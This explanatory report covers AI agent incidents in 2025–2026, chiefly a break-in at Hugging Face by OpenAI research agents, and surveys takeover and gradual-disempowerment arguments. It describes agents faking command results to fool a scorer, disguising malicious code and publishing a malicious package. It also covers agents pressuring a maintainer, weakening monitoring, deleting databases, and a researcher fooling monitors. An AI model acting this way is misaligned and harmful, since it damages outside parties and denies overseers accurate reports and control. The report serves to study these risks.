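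No agent in the records tried to alert a person, and only three to six considered it. Some reasoned that reporting the problem was not their task, and others that they had no way to report it. A simple reporting channel might have helped those who saw no way to report, but those who thought it was not their task would also have needed instructions or training that made reporting part of the job.

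The agents used a good deal of deception, mostly against the automated scorer. In at least 96 of about 1,300 records (roughly 7%), agents made a command's recorded result differ from what really happened. All the cases investigators found were small tests of the method. Attempts to mislead people were rare, though one agent gave its malicious change to Hugging Face's code a harmless-sounding description.

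### What the investigators could not establish

The independent inquiry covered only part of the case. Its official period began on 26 June, but nearly all the records it examined dated from 7 July or later. Its scope excluded OpenAI's security, its response to the alerts, its planned repairs, the origins of the behaviour in training, and whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern. Wijk and colleagues also did not see the technical report before it was published. The accounts of the events in May, the decision on 27 June and the training therefore rely on OpenAI's own statements.

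OpenAI could remove any information that wasn't already public. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30 and withheld some details of how it had trained and used the research model. The investigators say that, except where they note otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment, but they acknowledge that METR depends on good relations with AI companies and that they tried not to discourage companies from allowing similar inquiries. These concerns affected some of their decisions about the text, though they stand by their findings.

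The records were also too long for people to read, so the investigators, who spent six days at OpenAI, gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and they often accepted the attackers' point of view. For example, one described the disguised change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that it was malicious. The investigators saw no sign that the model had lied to them, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed. They couldn't question the research model because OpenAI had blocked access to it.

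Similar models can share blind spots when they check each other, so the labels for motives are less reliable than the basic counts. The evidence that the records were nearly complete is stronger. The analysis agents tried to trace 100 random messages from the board to the agents that wrote them. They found the exact action for 93 and a likely author for six more.

### How rare was the "confluence of events"?

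The two reports suggest that the conditions behind the break-in were fairly common and that some of them led to others. OpenAI makes it sound more like a coincidence, calling it the result of a "rare and unexpected confluence of events" and naming three: impossible tasks, models that persisted for a long time, and messages that led other agents away from their goals.

Impossible tasks were common in this test. No model had ever correctly answered 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. Some of these may just be very hard, but ExploitGym's creators estimate that about 30% to 40% of the tasks can't be solved in the intended way. The tasks that started the trouble in May came from other training runs. OpenAI says that faults in its systems and the scale of its training make it difficult to ensure that every problem can be solved as intended.

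OpenAI had also trained the research model to be persistent. It let some agents reason for far longer than its products allow, to measure their full ability. Agents given more reasoning effort were more likely to join the message board.

Agents built boards like this one repeatedly. They had built one in May and were using Artifactory in the same way in June. After OpenAI erased the messages, they built two more in a single day. Several OpenAI researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models had tended to improvise boards since at least May. Similar boards have appeared in incidents involving other companies' agents.

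The link between impossible tasks and the board is the strongest evidence against a coincidence. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. If the two conditions had been unrelated, that share would have been close to 22%. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

The number of agents also matters, because behaviour that is rare in a single run can be almost certain across a large test. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in July, and most never joined the board. If each had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a board, about 20 out of 20,000 would be expected to do so, and the chance that none would is about 1 in 500 million.

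OpenAI's description fits the final stage better. To reach Hugging Face's internal systems, the agents needed unknown flaws in Artifactory, exposed credentials and weaknesses at Hugging Face, and OpenAI's usual filters were off at the time. OpenAI's later tests suggest that its commercial safeguards would have made such an attack much less likely. But the agents found several flaws in Artifactory between May and July, and found exposed Hugging Face credentials on at least three occasions. If one of those openings had been closed, they might well have found another. The behaviour that led to the attack had been recurring in OpenAI's research systems for weeks, although an attack on this scale against an outside company was new.

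## How often have agent failures in 2025 and 2026 stayed small?

The break-in at Hugging Face is the best-documented case of small failures growing into a large one, but a single case can't show how often this happens. Many other agent failures came to light in 2025 and 2026. In December 2025, for example, researchers working with Alibaba's ROME model noticed agents trying to mine cryptocurrency and open hidden connections to outside computers, according to Hindustan Times.

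The table compares eleven other cases. "Not reported" means that the accounts discussed below don't give the detail.

| Case | First fault | What the agent did | Who was affected | What ended it | Detection lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Agent misread a routine task | Deleted a database and its backups | The company and its customers | Nothing was left to delete | Almost none |
| Meta researcher's inbox | Not reported | Deleted her emails | One user | Not reported | Noticed while under way |
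| False tip to police | Instructions didn't rule out sending forms | Invented a tip about a murder | Philadelphia police | A spam filter | 72 days |
| Anthropic test, Opus 4.7 | Test machine open to the internet by mistake | Took credentials and reached a database | One company | Not reported | Up to nearly four months |
| Anthropic test, research model | Same mistake | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one | One company | The agent stopped | Up to nearly four months |
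| OpenAI training run, 20 September | Not reported | Left its sandbox and used an outside chatbot | The chatbot's operator | Staff stopped the run | Minutes, then two more hours |
| Anthropic test, Mythos 5 | Test machine open to the internet by mistake | Published a malicious software package | 15 systems, including a security company's | The software registry removed the package | Up to nearly four months |
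| UK AI Security Institute tests | Open internet and a task that seemed impossible | Tried to plant malicious code in a public project | GitHub users | A maintainer refused the code, and staff stopped the tests | Up to three days |
| Meta's internal forum | Agent posted without approval | Gave advice that led to a data exposure | Meta | Not reported | Not reported |
| OpenAI email scripts | Agent lost track of its task | Wrote scripts to copy emails secretly | Nobody | The agent never ran them | Not reported |
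| Australian health portal | Not reported | Accessed private Medicare data | People whose data it held | Not reported | Not reported |

### Failures that ended with a single error

PocketOS is a start-up that makes booking software for car-rental firms. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, describes how an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the company's live database and every backup. The outage lasted 30 hours. Rental firms discovered on a Saturday morning that their bookings had vanished, according to *Inteligența artificială scapă de sub control în companii*, an article in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul.

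The harm spread to people who had never used the agent because the rental firms depended on the data it destroyed. The agent's error didn't cause further errors. The backups gave no protection because the same agent could delete them, which makes this a common-cause failure.

Adevărul also cites a Financial Times report that an AI agent caused two outages at Amazon's cloud business by accidentally deleting code. Amazon blamed human error. Both accounts could be true if an employee gave the agent more access than it needed. In another case, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, was away from her computer when her personal agent began deleting her emails, and she couldn't stop it from her phone. The loss grew with each deletion, but one deletion didn't make another more likely.

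On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip claiming it had seen someone matching a description near the scene of an unsolved murder. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions banned logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but didn't mention forms in general. The police system marked the message as spam, so no investigator received it, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*.

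*Rogue Anthropic AI agent files fabricated homicide tip with US police* (2026) reports that an Anthropic agent also filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the US State Department, which processed none of them. Nothing suggests that one application led to the next.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes more serious errors. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, and asked them to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of data. But the models could reach the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the tests.

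In one test, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs. It eventually recognised in all four that the system was real, but did not stop for that reason in any of them. In two, it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. The four attacks had the same cause, but none led to another.

An unreleased research model made the same initial mistake in a different test. It broke into a company's application but stopped when it noticed that the machine belonged to a cloud account unrelated to the exercise. Anthropic considers this encouraging, but cautions that three separate incidents aren't a controlled comparison of models.

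The September case at OpenAI was also small, but it lasted longer than necessary. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports the state's allegation, untested in court, that OpenAI noticed the agent's behaviour within minutes but the run continued for another two hours because nothing stopped it automatically.

### Failures that led to others

The same internet fault at Anthropic led to a chain of actions by Mythos 5. The model found setup instructions in the fictional environment that named a nonexistent Python package, and decided to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. It needed an email address to open a PyPI account, and believed it needed a phone number to get the email address. It tried to get money for a phone number and failed, then found a free email service that worked.

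Fifteen real systems ran the package during the hour or so it was available. One was a security company's malware scanner. The hidden code sent the company's credentials to the agent, which used them to enter more of the company's systems. The failure compounded because each step made the next possible, but Anthropic describes further access from only one of the 15 systems, and PyPI's security systems then removed the package.

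The model's mistaken belief about its environment also grew stronger during the run. Early on, it reasoned that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet were real. It then convinced itself that the environment was staged, partly because it took the computers' 2026 date as proof. When real scanners began installing the package, it assumed they were part of the exercise too.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, found a longer chain of events in its own cybersecurity tests. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a Mythos 5 agent that tried to add malicious code to a public software project on GitHub. It researched the project's maintainers and used invented identities to pressure one of them to approve the code. When someone challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name.

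The failure also spread between runs. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts and files. Later agents found and used them. Some prompts contained an error that made the task seem impossible without breaking its limits, but agents also broke the limits in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

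A human maintainer refused the malicious code, and AISI found no resulting harm. But AISI says that the margin between success and failure was narrow in several cases, and that the outcome depended on people's vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

An engineer at Meta asked an internal agent to analyse a question on a company forum, and the agent posted an answer without permission. A colleague followed its advice, which set off events that exposed sensitive data, according to *AI Agents Gone Rogue*, a list kept by the security vendor Oso. If someone had checked the answer before the colleague followed it, the unauthorised post would probably have done no harm.

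On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent's errors had built up within one training run. Schock (2026) explains in *OpenAI-Agent baute Skripte für heimliche Mail-Blindkopie* that the agent was supposed to write a document about health and fitness priorities. Partway through, the system compressed the record of its work to save space. The agent then looked for a script about vehicle costs that nobody had mentioned. When it found none, it began writing scripts that would secretly copy outgoing emails to an address it described as an "attacker", and it continued even after seeing the real task again. It never ran the scripts. OpenAI suspects, but isn't sure, that training models to resist hidden malicious instructions contributed.

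The Australian case is harder to classify. An OpenAI agent broke into a government health portal and accessed private Medicare data, and the company apologised in September. CNA's *Anthropic AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia police website* (2026) calls this the first known case of an agent exploiting a government website. News accounts describe the result but not the steps that led to it, so the break-in could have been a single act or the end of a longer chain of events.

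### How much the delays mattered

In these cases, the time it took to detect a failure was a poor guide to the damage. PocketOS's founder noticed the deletion almost immediately, but nine seconds had been enough to destroy the data. Anthropic took 72 days to discover the false tip and another nine days to tell the police, who called the delay "unacceptable". The delay did not add to the harm, though, because the tip was in a spam folder and couldn't cause anything else.

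A delay is more serious when later agents can build on what earlier ones left behind. The unsanctioned activity in AISI's tests ran from 25 to 28 July, and every new run during that time gave an agent another chance to find the abandoned accounts. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

Late detection can also increase the harm from an attack that has finished. Anthropic identified its three break-ins on 24 July, although the earliest dated from April. The two affected organisations it reached hadn't noticed anything. Until someone told them, they had no reason to replace stolen credentials or fix the weaknesses the agents had used.

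### What 10 runs in 122 can show

AISI's tests are unusual because the number of attempts is public. Agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or 8%. If the runs were independent and equally risky, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate would be about 4.5% to 14%.

Neither condition holds. The tests covered seven models, and Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten runs:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
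|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The overall figure therefore depends heavily on how often AISI tested each model. The runs also weren't independent, because some agents used what others had left behind. If four of the ten had gone wrong only for that reason, starting each run from a clean state would have cut the total to six, or 5%.

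The figure is also weak evidence about ordinary products. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. For this reason, Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* warns against treating the result as a failure rate for commercial AI. A customer's agent may have stronger safeguards, an easier task and no reason to attack anything. It may also have access to a live database, which AISI's agents didn't need.

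In Anthropic's review, six of 141,006 runs led to break-ins, or about 1 in 23,500. That rate is some 1,900 times lower than AISI's, even though both organisations tested Mythos 5. Anthropic counted only runs in which a model broke into a real organisation, whereas AISI counted any unsanctioned action on the live internet. Anthropic's total also includes every run in which a model could have obtained internet access, and the company doesn't say how many had an open connection.

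A rate as low as Anthropic's can still matter at scale. A million similar runs would produce about 43 with break-ins.

### What the collections include

For most agent failures, nobody has published the number of times agents were used, so the failure rate can't be calculated. Hindustan Times reported that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, counted 11.3 loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, up about 8% from a previous peak of 10.5 in March. If companies had used agents 50% more over the same period, incidents per use would have fallen by about 28%.

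METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is narrower and more detailed. It lists 44 cases in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions, which excludes honest mistakes such as misreading a task. Of these, 18 came from METR's own tests of models' abilities, 24 from public documents, and two from companies that shared them anonymously. METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. It also judged more than 100 solutions in its own tests to be cheating, but included only those that seemed most interesting after a quick review.

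Anthropic's published reports on its models supplied 21 of the 44 cases, compared with three from an OpenAI blog post. This doesn't show that Anthropic's agents behave worse, because METR can collect more cases from companies that publish detailed reports, and a company can appear to have no failures if it publishes nothing.

In 25 of the cases, agents both exceeded their limits and tried to deceive someone. None of these agents took effective steps to disable monitoring or erase the evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught them all. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two October cases in which agents came closer to disabling monitoring by weakening safety monitoring while doing coding work.

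The Vienna Agentic Incidents Database contains 30 cases involving autonomous agents since 2022, according to ITWeb, a technology news site. They include deleted files and databases, break-ins, unauthorised payments and interference with shutdown controls. A chatbot giving a wrong answer would presumably not count by itself. The database must also leave out many agent failures, since at least 14 of METR's 44 can't be among its 30. In the summer, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience counted more than 30 cases every three days.

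Older collections of AI incidents cover different kinds of cases from those in the first table. In MIT's analysis of the AI Incident Database, only 2% of reported incidents occurred before a system's release, and about half were intentional. At least seven of the eleven cases in the table happened during testing or training, and none had a human attacker directing the agent.

Collections also differ in what they count as an incident. ITWeb reports that OpenAI disclosed 53 cases of agents uploading users' images to outside platforms, which could be 53 incidents or one fault repeated 53 times. AISI listed 19 unsanctioned actions but says they weren't separate incidents. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) defines an incident as an event that directly or indirectly causes harm, which would exclude the email scripts that OpenAI's agent never ran.

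Surveys and forecasts from companies that sell advice or security products are even weaker evidence. Forrester found that 49% of security decision-makers named agentic AI as a concern, which does not show how often agents fail. Gartner predicts that by 2029 at least 70% of organisations using agents in production will have a significant service, security or cost incident partly because of inadequate controls. This prediction is not a record of actual incidents, and the category is so broad that it might include an unexpectedly large bill.

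### How reporting distorts the count

Public totals can be too low because companies miss failures or don't disclose them. California's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 loss-of-control incidents by 16 November but had told investigators about more than 80. IBTimes UK says the larger figure doesn't mean 80 successful attacks.

OpenAI also didn't initially disclose that its agents had been writing on outside websites. Independent researchers found roughly 17,000 posts on a German software wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI said that it had considered the episode similar to others it had already shared, and that the field had no clear standard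 for reporting such behaviour.

Greater attention, however, raises the number of reported incidents. Anthropic searched its old test records only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, so incidents from earlier months became public in July. A rise in reports that summer may therefore partly reflect more searching. News coverage can also make minor events sound alike. Outlook India's *In America, OpenAI's "Rogue" AI Agents Are Now Showing Up* distinguishes three cases involving US government websites. Agents read public information on one agency's sites, used credentials found online to get public data from another, and apparently tried and failed to hack a third. A simple tally would count all three equally as rogue agent incidents.

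Reporting also affects how common compounding seems. Suppose agents produce 1,000 failures that stop after one step and ten that continue for 50 steps, and each step has a 2% chance of attracting attention. People would notice about 20 of the short failures and about six of the long ones. The long failures would make up about 24% of known cases but only 1% of all failures.

The bias also runs in the opposite direction, because investigators may not connect the steps of a chain. If nobody at Meta had traced the data exposure to the agent's post, the exposure would have looked like an employee's mistake. Staff also stop tests once they discover a problem, so nobody learns how far the failure would have spread.

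### How many of the failures compounded

One failure led to others in four of the eleven cases: AISI's tests, Mythos 5's malicious package, the advice on Meta's forum and OpenAI's email scripts. The email scripts are the weakest example, because the errors stayed inside a single run and harmed nobody. In six cases, all the known damage came from a single error or from the same error repeated. The Medicare case could belong to either group.

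This doesn't mean that about a third of agent failures compound, because the eleven cases are ones that somebody noticed, investigated and made public. The example of long and short chains shows how far such a sample can mislead. None of the accounts contains enough information to estimate a growth factor. They do show that one agent failure can lead to another in cases besides Hugging Face, including through abandoned accounts, public software and a person who trusts bad advice.

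None of the eleven cases is known to have grown to the scale of the Hugging Face break-in. The cases in which one failure led to another weren't always the most harmful. PocketOS lost its data and 30 hours of service after a single error, while AISI found no lasting harm from an agent that spent days trying to deceive people.

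## Could such failures end in catastrophe?

No reported AI failure in 2025 or 2026 came close to a global catastrophe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls a risk catastrophic if it affects about a tenth of the world's population, some 800 million people, and existential if humanity could never recover from it. By comparison, the agents that broke into Hugging Face copied private data and credentials. Anyone who thinks such failures could end in catastrophe has to explain how the harm would become vastly larger and why people wouldn't stop it before then.

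Researchers have described two main ways such failures could lead to catastrophe. A single chain of failures might leave AI systems permanently beyond human control, or many smaller harms might weaken society without a major accident.

Either argument also has to show that the damage would last. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three permanent outcomes: human extinction, a collapse from which civilisation can't recover, and people's permanent loss of influence over their future. A financial crash or even an unprecedented global disaster need not lead to any of these, because people live in many places and some would adapt. Evidence for one step towards such an outcome, such as an agent escaping from a sandbox, is not evidence for the later steps.

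### A chain that ends in lasting loss of control

To stay beyond human control, agents would probably need access to important systems, a way to persist, money and computing power, the ability to resist shutdown, and some way to affect the world beyond computers. Sienicki and Sienicki give a similar list and add technical ability, autonomy and skill at anticipating opponents. They don't treat every item as necessary, since a system could do great harm without some of them, and they give no probabilities.

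The most direct evidence comes from METR's first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and received confidential information about how the companies used them. According to the summary in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down.

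The evidence for access is strong. In July, OpenAI's agents gained control of machines at both Hugging Face and OpenAI.

It is less clear whether agents can persist. Agents running on one model used keys that agents on another had left behind, and later agents in AISI's tests reused abandoned accounts. The keys and accounts remained available to new agents, but people still had to launch those agents. At Hugging Face, most of the attacking agents stopped at the same moment, apparently because an outside process ended their runs.

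Agents have had little success getting resources of their own. Mythos 5 tried and failed to get money for a phone number. OpenAI's agents did take over a program belonging to another company's customer, but they relied on OpenAI for the computing power that ran their model.

Agents also haven't shown that they can resist a determined shutdown. OpenAI was slow to stop its tests in July, but once responders acted, the agents could not keep them out, which fits METR's conclusion. This test was limited because the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer and mostly weren't trying to survive a human investigation.

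The evidence is weakest on whether agents can affect the world beyond computers. None of the incidents described so far involved agents controlling weapons, factories or power stations. But an agent could affect the physical world without a robot by persuading people to act for it. In AISI's tests, one agent tried to pressure a software maintainer, who refused.

METR also found that agents faced with hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits in order to finish, or to appear to have finished. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken extreme steps to gain long-term power. A lasting rogue deployment would most need strategic judgement, stealth and the ability to predict an opponent's moves, and agents were noticeably worse at these than at programming.

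These findings may not hold for long. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible in the months after its report. A METR researcher who spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes, the equivalent of a model's chain of thought. METR thought that monitoring AI reasoning was likely to work because the leading models couldn't reason at length without writing their reasoning down. The design of OpenAI's Astra, released four months later, weakens this assumption.

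A long list of conditions for catastrophe gives less reassurance when one cause can meet several of them. If five conditions each have a 50% chance and are independent, all five will hold about 3% of the time. But a more capable generation of models could make them all more likely at once. Suppose that generation has a 20% chance of arriving, and each condition has a 90% chance if it arrives and a 40% chance if it doesn't. Each condition still has a 50% chance overall, but the chance of all five rises to about 13%. These figures are invented only to illustrate this, and the true ones could be far lower.

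### From a rogue deployment to a takeover

Even a rogue deployment that survived for weeks would be far from permanent control. Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, described the steps between the two in a personal retrospective in late August. Before the investigation, she had assumed that a few agents had escaped separately and were looking for answers to their tasks. She was surprised by how many supposedly isolated agents had worked together, some risking their own success to help the group.

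In her scenario, agents first set up a hidden deployment inside an AI company. They weaken the systems meant to detect it and bring later, more capable models into the group. As the company hands over more of its work to AI, the group gains control of how the company develops its next models. By then, governments and armed forces may depend on those models, which could let the group seize military power.

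To Cotra, the break-in felt more than halfway from the reward hacking known six months earlier to a full takeover. She thought leading agents would probably be able to establish a hidden deployment, the first step in her scenario, within another six months. She didn't predict a takeover in that time.

"Halfway" is hard to interpret because nobody has a scale to measure the distance. The July agents had moved a long way in numbers, cooperation and ambition. They had made little progress towards independent resources or physical power, and Cotra notes that they weren't trying very hard to hide from people. Her scenario also requires company staff to miss the problem through several generations of models. This is conceivable because OpenAI missed or misjudged several signals between May and July, but those failures lasted weeks and left extensive records.

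In a takeover like this, the agents would use the company's own computers and staff, so they wouldn't have to build an independent base first. They would still have to survive what METR calls an active investigation.

### Harms that weaken society

The alternative argument needs no rogue deployment. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes "accumulative" risk, in which lesser disruptions gradually weaken society until one more shock causes a collapse it can't recover from. The argument has four premises:

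1. Many different AI systems cause local disruptions, such as fraud, job losses or security breaches.
2. Each disruption spreads to some connected parts of society, though not to all of them.
3. Disruptions from different systems make each other worse.
4. As the damage builds up, society becomes less able to correct itself, so each new disruption is more likely to add to the damage.

The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise. Suppose a country suffers 100 new disruptions a year and repairs 95% of them. If the repair rate stays the same, 50 unrepaired disruptions will have built up after ten years. Now suppose the number of new disruptions stays at 100 a year, but every five unrepaired disruptions lower the repair rate by one percentage point. After ten years there will be about 130 unrepaired disruptions, and in the eighteenth year the country will no longer be able to repair anything.

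Kasirzadeh illustrates the argument with an imagined world in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, fake videos have made public debate almost impossible, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power across three continents. Already unstable markets crash, people who no longer trust official information riot, and governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

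Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that today's world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. This explains how a collapse could spread, but not why it would be permanent. Economies did recover from much of the pandemic's disruption. Grey and Segerie, who take existential risk seriously, note an argument that an irrecoverable collapse is possible but extremely unlikely.

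Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh accepts that the model is complex but considers this a strength, because it directs attention to warning signs that a simpler one would miss. She proposes a network of bodies that would monitor different sectors and share what they find, much as financial regulators do. She also acknowledges that researchers don't yet know which signals would show that society is approaching a threshold. Until they do, the fourth premise will be difficult to test.

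### Getting what we can measure

A wrong reward can make a machine neglect whatever the reward leaves out. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano imagines this happening across a whole society.

In his first story, the trouble starts because some goals are much easier to measure than others. A police force can count reported crimes more easily than it can tell how much crime it prevents. Machine learning is very good at improving a number by trial and error, so it strengthens the pursuit of measurable goals much more than the rest. At first, people notice when a measure goes wrong and correct it. As the systems grow more complex, people can no longer make these corrections without more AI, which also pursues something measurable. Police systems end up hiding crimes and suppressing complaints, and companies raise their profits by manipulating customers.

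There may be no moment when everyone agrees that society has lost control. People really do become richer for a while, and a country that slows down falls behind its rivals.

Christiano's second story concerns systems that seek influence. Developers try many patterns of behaviour in training and keep those that score well. A system that sought influence would score well, because pleasing its developers is a good way to get it. Testing for good behaviour may then select systems that are good at appearing well behaved. If society comes to depend on such systems, a war, natural disaster or cyberattack could make many of them fail or turn against people at the same time, and humanity might not recover. Christiano says he doesn't know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems.

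So far, the evidence fits his first story better. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to get a high score. Many also sought shared systems or credentials, which resembles only the early steps of influence-seeking, but they apparently did so to finish the test.

Readers on LessWrong, the forum that hosts *What failure looks like*, questioned how the stories would end. Wei Dai thought AI could cause disaster in too many ways for one vivid account to cover. For example, companies run by AI might merge until one system controlled a country's whole economy. Christiano agreed that this could make matters worse but said he wanted to show how things might fail under conditions close to business as usual.

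Carl Shulman objected that Christiano's wording obscured the role of force, because AI systems that permanently overruled people would have to control the armies. Christiano accepted that he had been unclear about the end state. Shulman also thought a world where people had lost only some control would be unstable. If people had AI that mostly did what they wanted, they would use it to build better AI and undo the manipulation. If they had lost the power to do that, they would soon lose nearly all control. If Shulman is right, the slow decline Christiano described might be only a brief stage before recovery or takeover.

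Christiano was more hopeful than his stories suggest. He wrote in the same discussion that people would most likely solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could lose control even if no AI system ever sought power. They claim that economies, governments and cultures currently serve human interests fairly well, but not automatically. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and also because the systems need human work and thought. For example, a government that depends on taxes from workers has a reason to keep them healthy and educated.

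If AI takes over most of this work, the researchers expect both kinds of influence to weaken. A strike achieves little when machines can do the job. A government that lives on taxes from AI companies has less reason to care what its citizens want. AI may also pursue harmful incentives, such as the profit from an addictive product, more effectively than people did. The harm then spreads between systems, because companies can use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes them richer still. Eventually, people may be unable to get even the basic resources they need.

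Kulveit and colleagues point out that wages have made up about 60% of the US economy for over a century. If the economy starts at 100 and grows tenfold while wages fall to 10% of it, total wages rise from 60 to 100. Workers are then richer but control a much smaller share of what the economy produces, which the researchers call relative disempowerment. If the economy only triples, total wages fall to 30. People may then struggle to afford food and housing in a country that looks rich, which is absolute disempowerment. Income from shares or government payments could make up the difference, but government payments would last only as long as the government chose to continue them.

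The 60% figure can also support the opposite conclusion, because it stayed stable through a century in which machines took over much human work. Kulveit and colleagues reply that those machines did narrow tasks and left people free to move to more complex ones, whereas AI may outperform people at nearly all mental work. Their argument therefore depends on how general AI becomes. METR found that agents are weaker when a task needs strategic judgement, which suggests that people still have an advantage in some important work. But it also found that agents could complete some software projects that take people weeks.

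*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a simplified version of this route, from more capable AI to widespread use, lost jobs and people who can't meet their basic needs. It concludes that much of the protection would have to come after AI systems were in use, for example by ensuring that people's needs were met. Fixing an individual model would not prevent this harm, because the model could work exactly as its owner intended.

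### Would people resist?

All these gradual accounts depend on people failing to stop a decline that lasts for years. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people won't necessarily notice the decline and organise to stop it. Economic growth could hide it for a while, and the remedies could weaken at the same time. For instance, voters might want the state to protect their jobs just as AI companies are gaining influence over the state.

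In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) thinks these accounts leave out too much of how societies behave. Jedlička objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group rely only on feedback that makes matters worse, and describe a society that slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. The paper cites the military historian Alex Roland, who wrote that technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. History contains many cases in which people organised against a technology, redirected it or refused to use it.

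The criticism is partly fair. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries, and in her analysis of politics, citizens resist surveillance, although governments respond with more of it. Kulveit and colleagues also discuss resistance and explain why it might fail. But neither they nor Kasirzadeh measure how strong the opposition would be, so they can't show that it would lose.

Events in 2026 give Jedlička some support. Within months, the Hugging Face break-in and the incidents that followed had led to lawsuits, investigations and training pauses, and the leaders of Finland and Norway had called for a legal ban on systems that fail safety tests. It is too early to know whether these responses will last once the incidents are no longer in the news.

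Jedlička doesn't conclude that the future is safe, because people's expectations about AI could cause upheaval before the technology does, just as a false rumour can cause a run on a healthy bank. Conflict over AI might slow a dangerous trend or start a different crisis.

Resistance may also come too late. In a 2021 interview with AXRP, a podcast about AI risk, Christiano imagined people delegating their work to a collective of 100 billion AI workers. By then, he argued, people would have no other way to get the work done, and the collective would be powerful enough to stop them from taking the work back. Jedlička's objection is much weaker once society reaches that point.

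### Does slow adoption protect people?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute the assumption that AI will transform society quickly enough to overwhelm it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides on their work, Narayanan distinguishes between inventing a method, building useful products, early adoption, and the slower adaptation of people and organisations. A model may do well on tests long before anyone turns it into a product that a hospital or factory can rely on. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, buying more computer chips can't remove most of these delays because they come from people and institutions.

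On this view, institutions have time to learn from problems as they appear. The review adds that Narayanan and Kapoor consider it premature to write laws against catastrophic harm from future AI, since such laws would probably aim at the wrong problems. Their later essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, gives some support for this. Many people predicted that AI would soon manipulate elections, which hasn't happened, but few foresaw the harm that flattering chatbots would do to some users.

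Slow adoption is a strong reason to doubt that agents will soon control farms, factories and armies, but a much weaker reason to dismiss the danger inside AI companies, which can use a new model before anyone else. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to release. METR found that agents were already doing significant engineering work at the companies it studied. The kind of takeover Cotra describes could begin inside an AI company, though the later steps would still depend on how much governments and armies relied on AI.

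Slowness does not by itself refute the gradual accounts either. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that a transformation can arrive gradually and still be unlike any earlier one. Kulveit and colleagues' argument would hold even if the change took decades, but it would fail if institutions used that time to find new ways to protect people whose work they no longer needed. Narayanan and Kapoor can point to many past technologies that societies adapted to, but in those cases institutions still depended on human workers.

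### Do visible incidents prompt repair?

Sceptics can also argue that when a failure is large enough to notice, people fix its cause. Something like this happened in 2026, when the Hugging Face break-in led OpenAI to extend its monitoring and Anthropic to search its old test records.

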